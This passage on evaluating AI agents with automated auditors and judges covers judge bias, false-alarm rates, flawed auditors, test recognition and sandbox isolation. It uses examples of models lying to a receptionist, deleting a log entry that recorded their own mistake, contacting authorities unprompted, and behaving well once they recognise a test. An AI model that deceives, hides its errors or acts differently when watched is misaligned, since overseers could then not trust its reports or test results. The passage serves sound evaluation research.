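Gupta and colleagues compared 11 language models with human raters on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions using these two models, which probably improved the models' results. They had also picked transcripts from the whole range of scores. In a normal set of tests, most transcripts are harmless, and many similar cases are harder to rank correctly than clear extremes.

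In another check, Gupta and colleagues instructed a language model to show one of ten odd habits, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and hid the instruction from the judge. Bloom's scores clearly separated the instructed model from the ordinary one for every habit except self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed just as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can find a habit described in advance and shown openly. Finding one that a model tries to conceal would be harder.

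Judges can favour related models. In the first Petri study, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misbehaviour than the other judges did, while mostly agreeing with them about other companies' models. The usual remedy is to average several judges' scores, and Petri 2.0 used one judge each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This should reduce the bias, but the average can still be wrong because language models make many of the same mistakes.

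Even a judge that agrees well with people can raise mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 transcripts contain a lie, and the judge flags 90% of the lies and 2% of the honest transcripts. It flags 45 lies and 199 honest transcripts, so only 18% of the flagged transcripts contain a lie. A person can read all 244 in about a week and discard the false alarms. Probably nobody will read the other 9,756, which include the five lies the judge missed.

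### When the environment differs from its design

An auditor can also end up running a different test from the one in the seed. Anthropic wanted to know whether a target that found evidence of wrongdoing would report it without being asked. Sometimes the auditor cast the target as an assistant that told the user about the problem and waited for instructions. The auditor then asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" A target that then contacted the authorities was following a hint, so its behaviour was weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. As auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the more basic mistake of confusing itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts.

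The researchers could find these faults by reading transcripts and reduced them with better instructions. Using a real harness also helps because, as Meridian Labs points out, it leaves fewer ways for the simulated environment to differ from the real one.

Environments that run code also depend on the assumption that nothing in the test can affect anything outside it. In 2026 several developers disclosed that tests they had assumed to be isolated had reached real systems. A transcript may not reveal this, because a real system and a simulated one can return the same text. Somebody who didn't build the environment should therefore verify its isolation separately, before the target starts and again after every change.

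### What clean and alarming results support

Suppose the clinic's engineer runs 1,000 tests and the judge finds no lies. Let q be the share of comparable real situations in which the agent would lie, a the share of tests in which it recognises the test and therefore behaves, and m the share of lies that the judge misses. If these are independent of one another, the judge should find a lie in a share of tests equal to

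q(1 − a)(1 − m)

With 1,000 clean tests, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that this product is at most about 0.3%. The bound on q itself depends on the other two numbers:

| Tests recognised, a | Lies missed, m | Upper bound on q |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.75% |
| 90% | 20% | 3.75% |
| 100% | 20% | None |

The engineer could estimate m by having people read a sample of transcripts that contain lies. There is no good way to measure a, since a target may recognise a test without saying so. The scenarios may also differ from the real clinic in ways that affect how often the agent lies. The δ bound for the self-parking car can't be applied here without matched tests in real use.

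An audit can also miss a problem because the auditor lacks skill. One of the ten habits in the Bloom experiment was becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the model instructed to show this habit scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model. With other auditors, the gap was about six points. An engineer who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the model barely had the habit.

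An alarming result is much easier to check, because there is a transcript to read. If the agent did lie to the receptionist, the engineer knows that it can lie in such a situation, even if the other 999 tests were unrealistic. As with the self-parking car, tests are better at finding failures than at ruling them out. But the engineer can't infer from one confirmed lie how often the agent would lie in the clinic, particularly if the auditor had undone several honest answers first.

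A judge's label may not explain the behaviour it describes. When Anthropic investigated why target models reported wrongdoing, it changed one part of the scenario at a time. In one version, the company was discharging clean water into the sea, and its documents said that this was harmless but that staff should keep it quiet. The models reported the company less often than when it did real harm, but some still reported it. They seem to have been responding partly to the way the story was told, so the label "whistleblowing" would be accurate but misleading about the cause.

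Similarly, if the agent deleted the log entry that showed its mistake, the clinic's engineer could connect the agent to a copy of the real booking software and repeat the test with a double booking that the receptionist had made. If the agent also deleted the entry showing the receptionist's mistake, it might just be tidying the log, which would still be a fault but would need a different fix.
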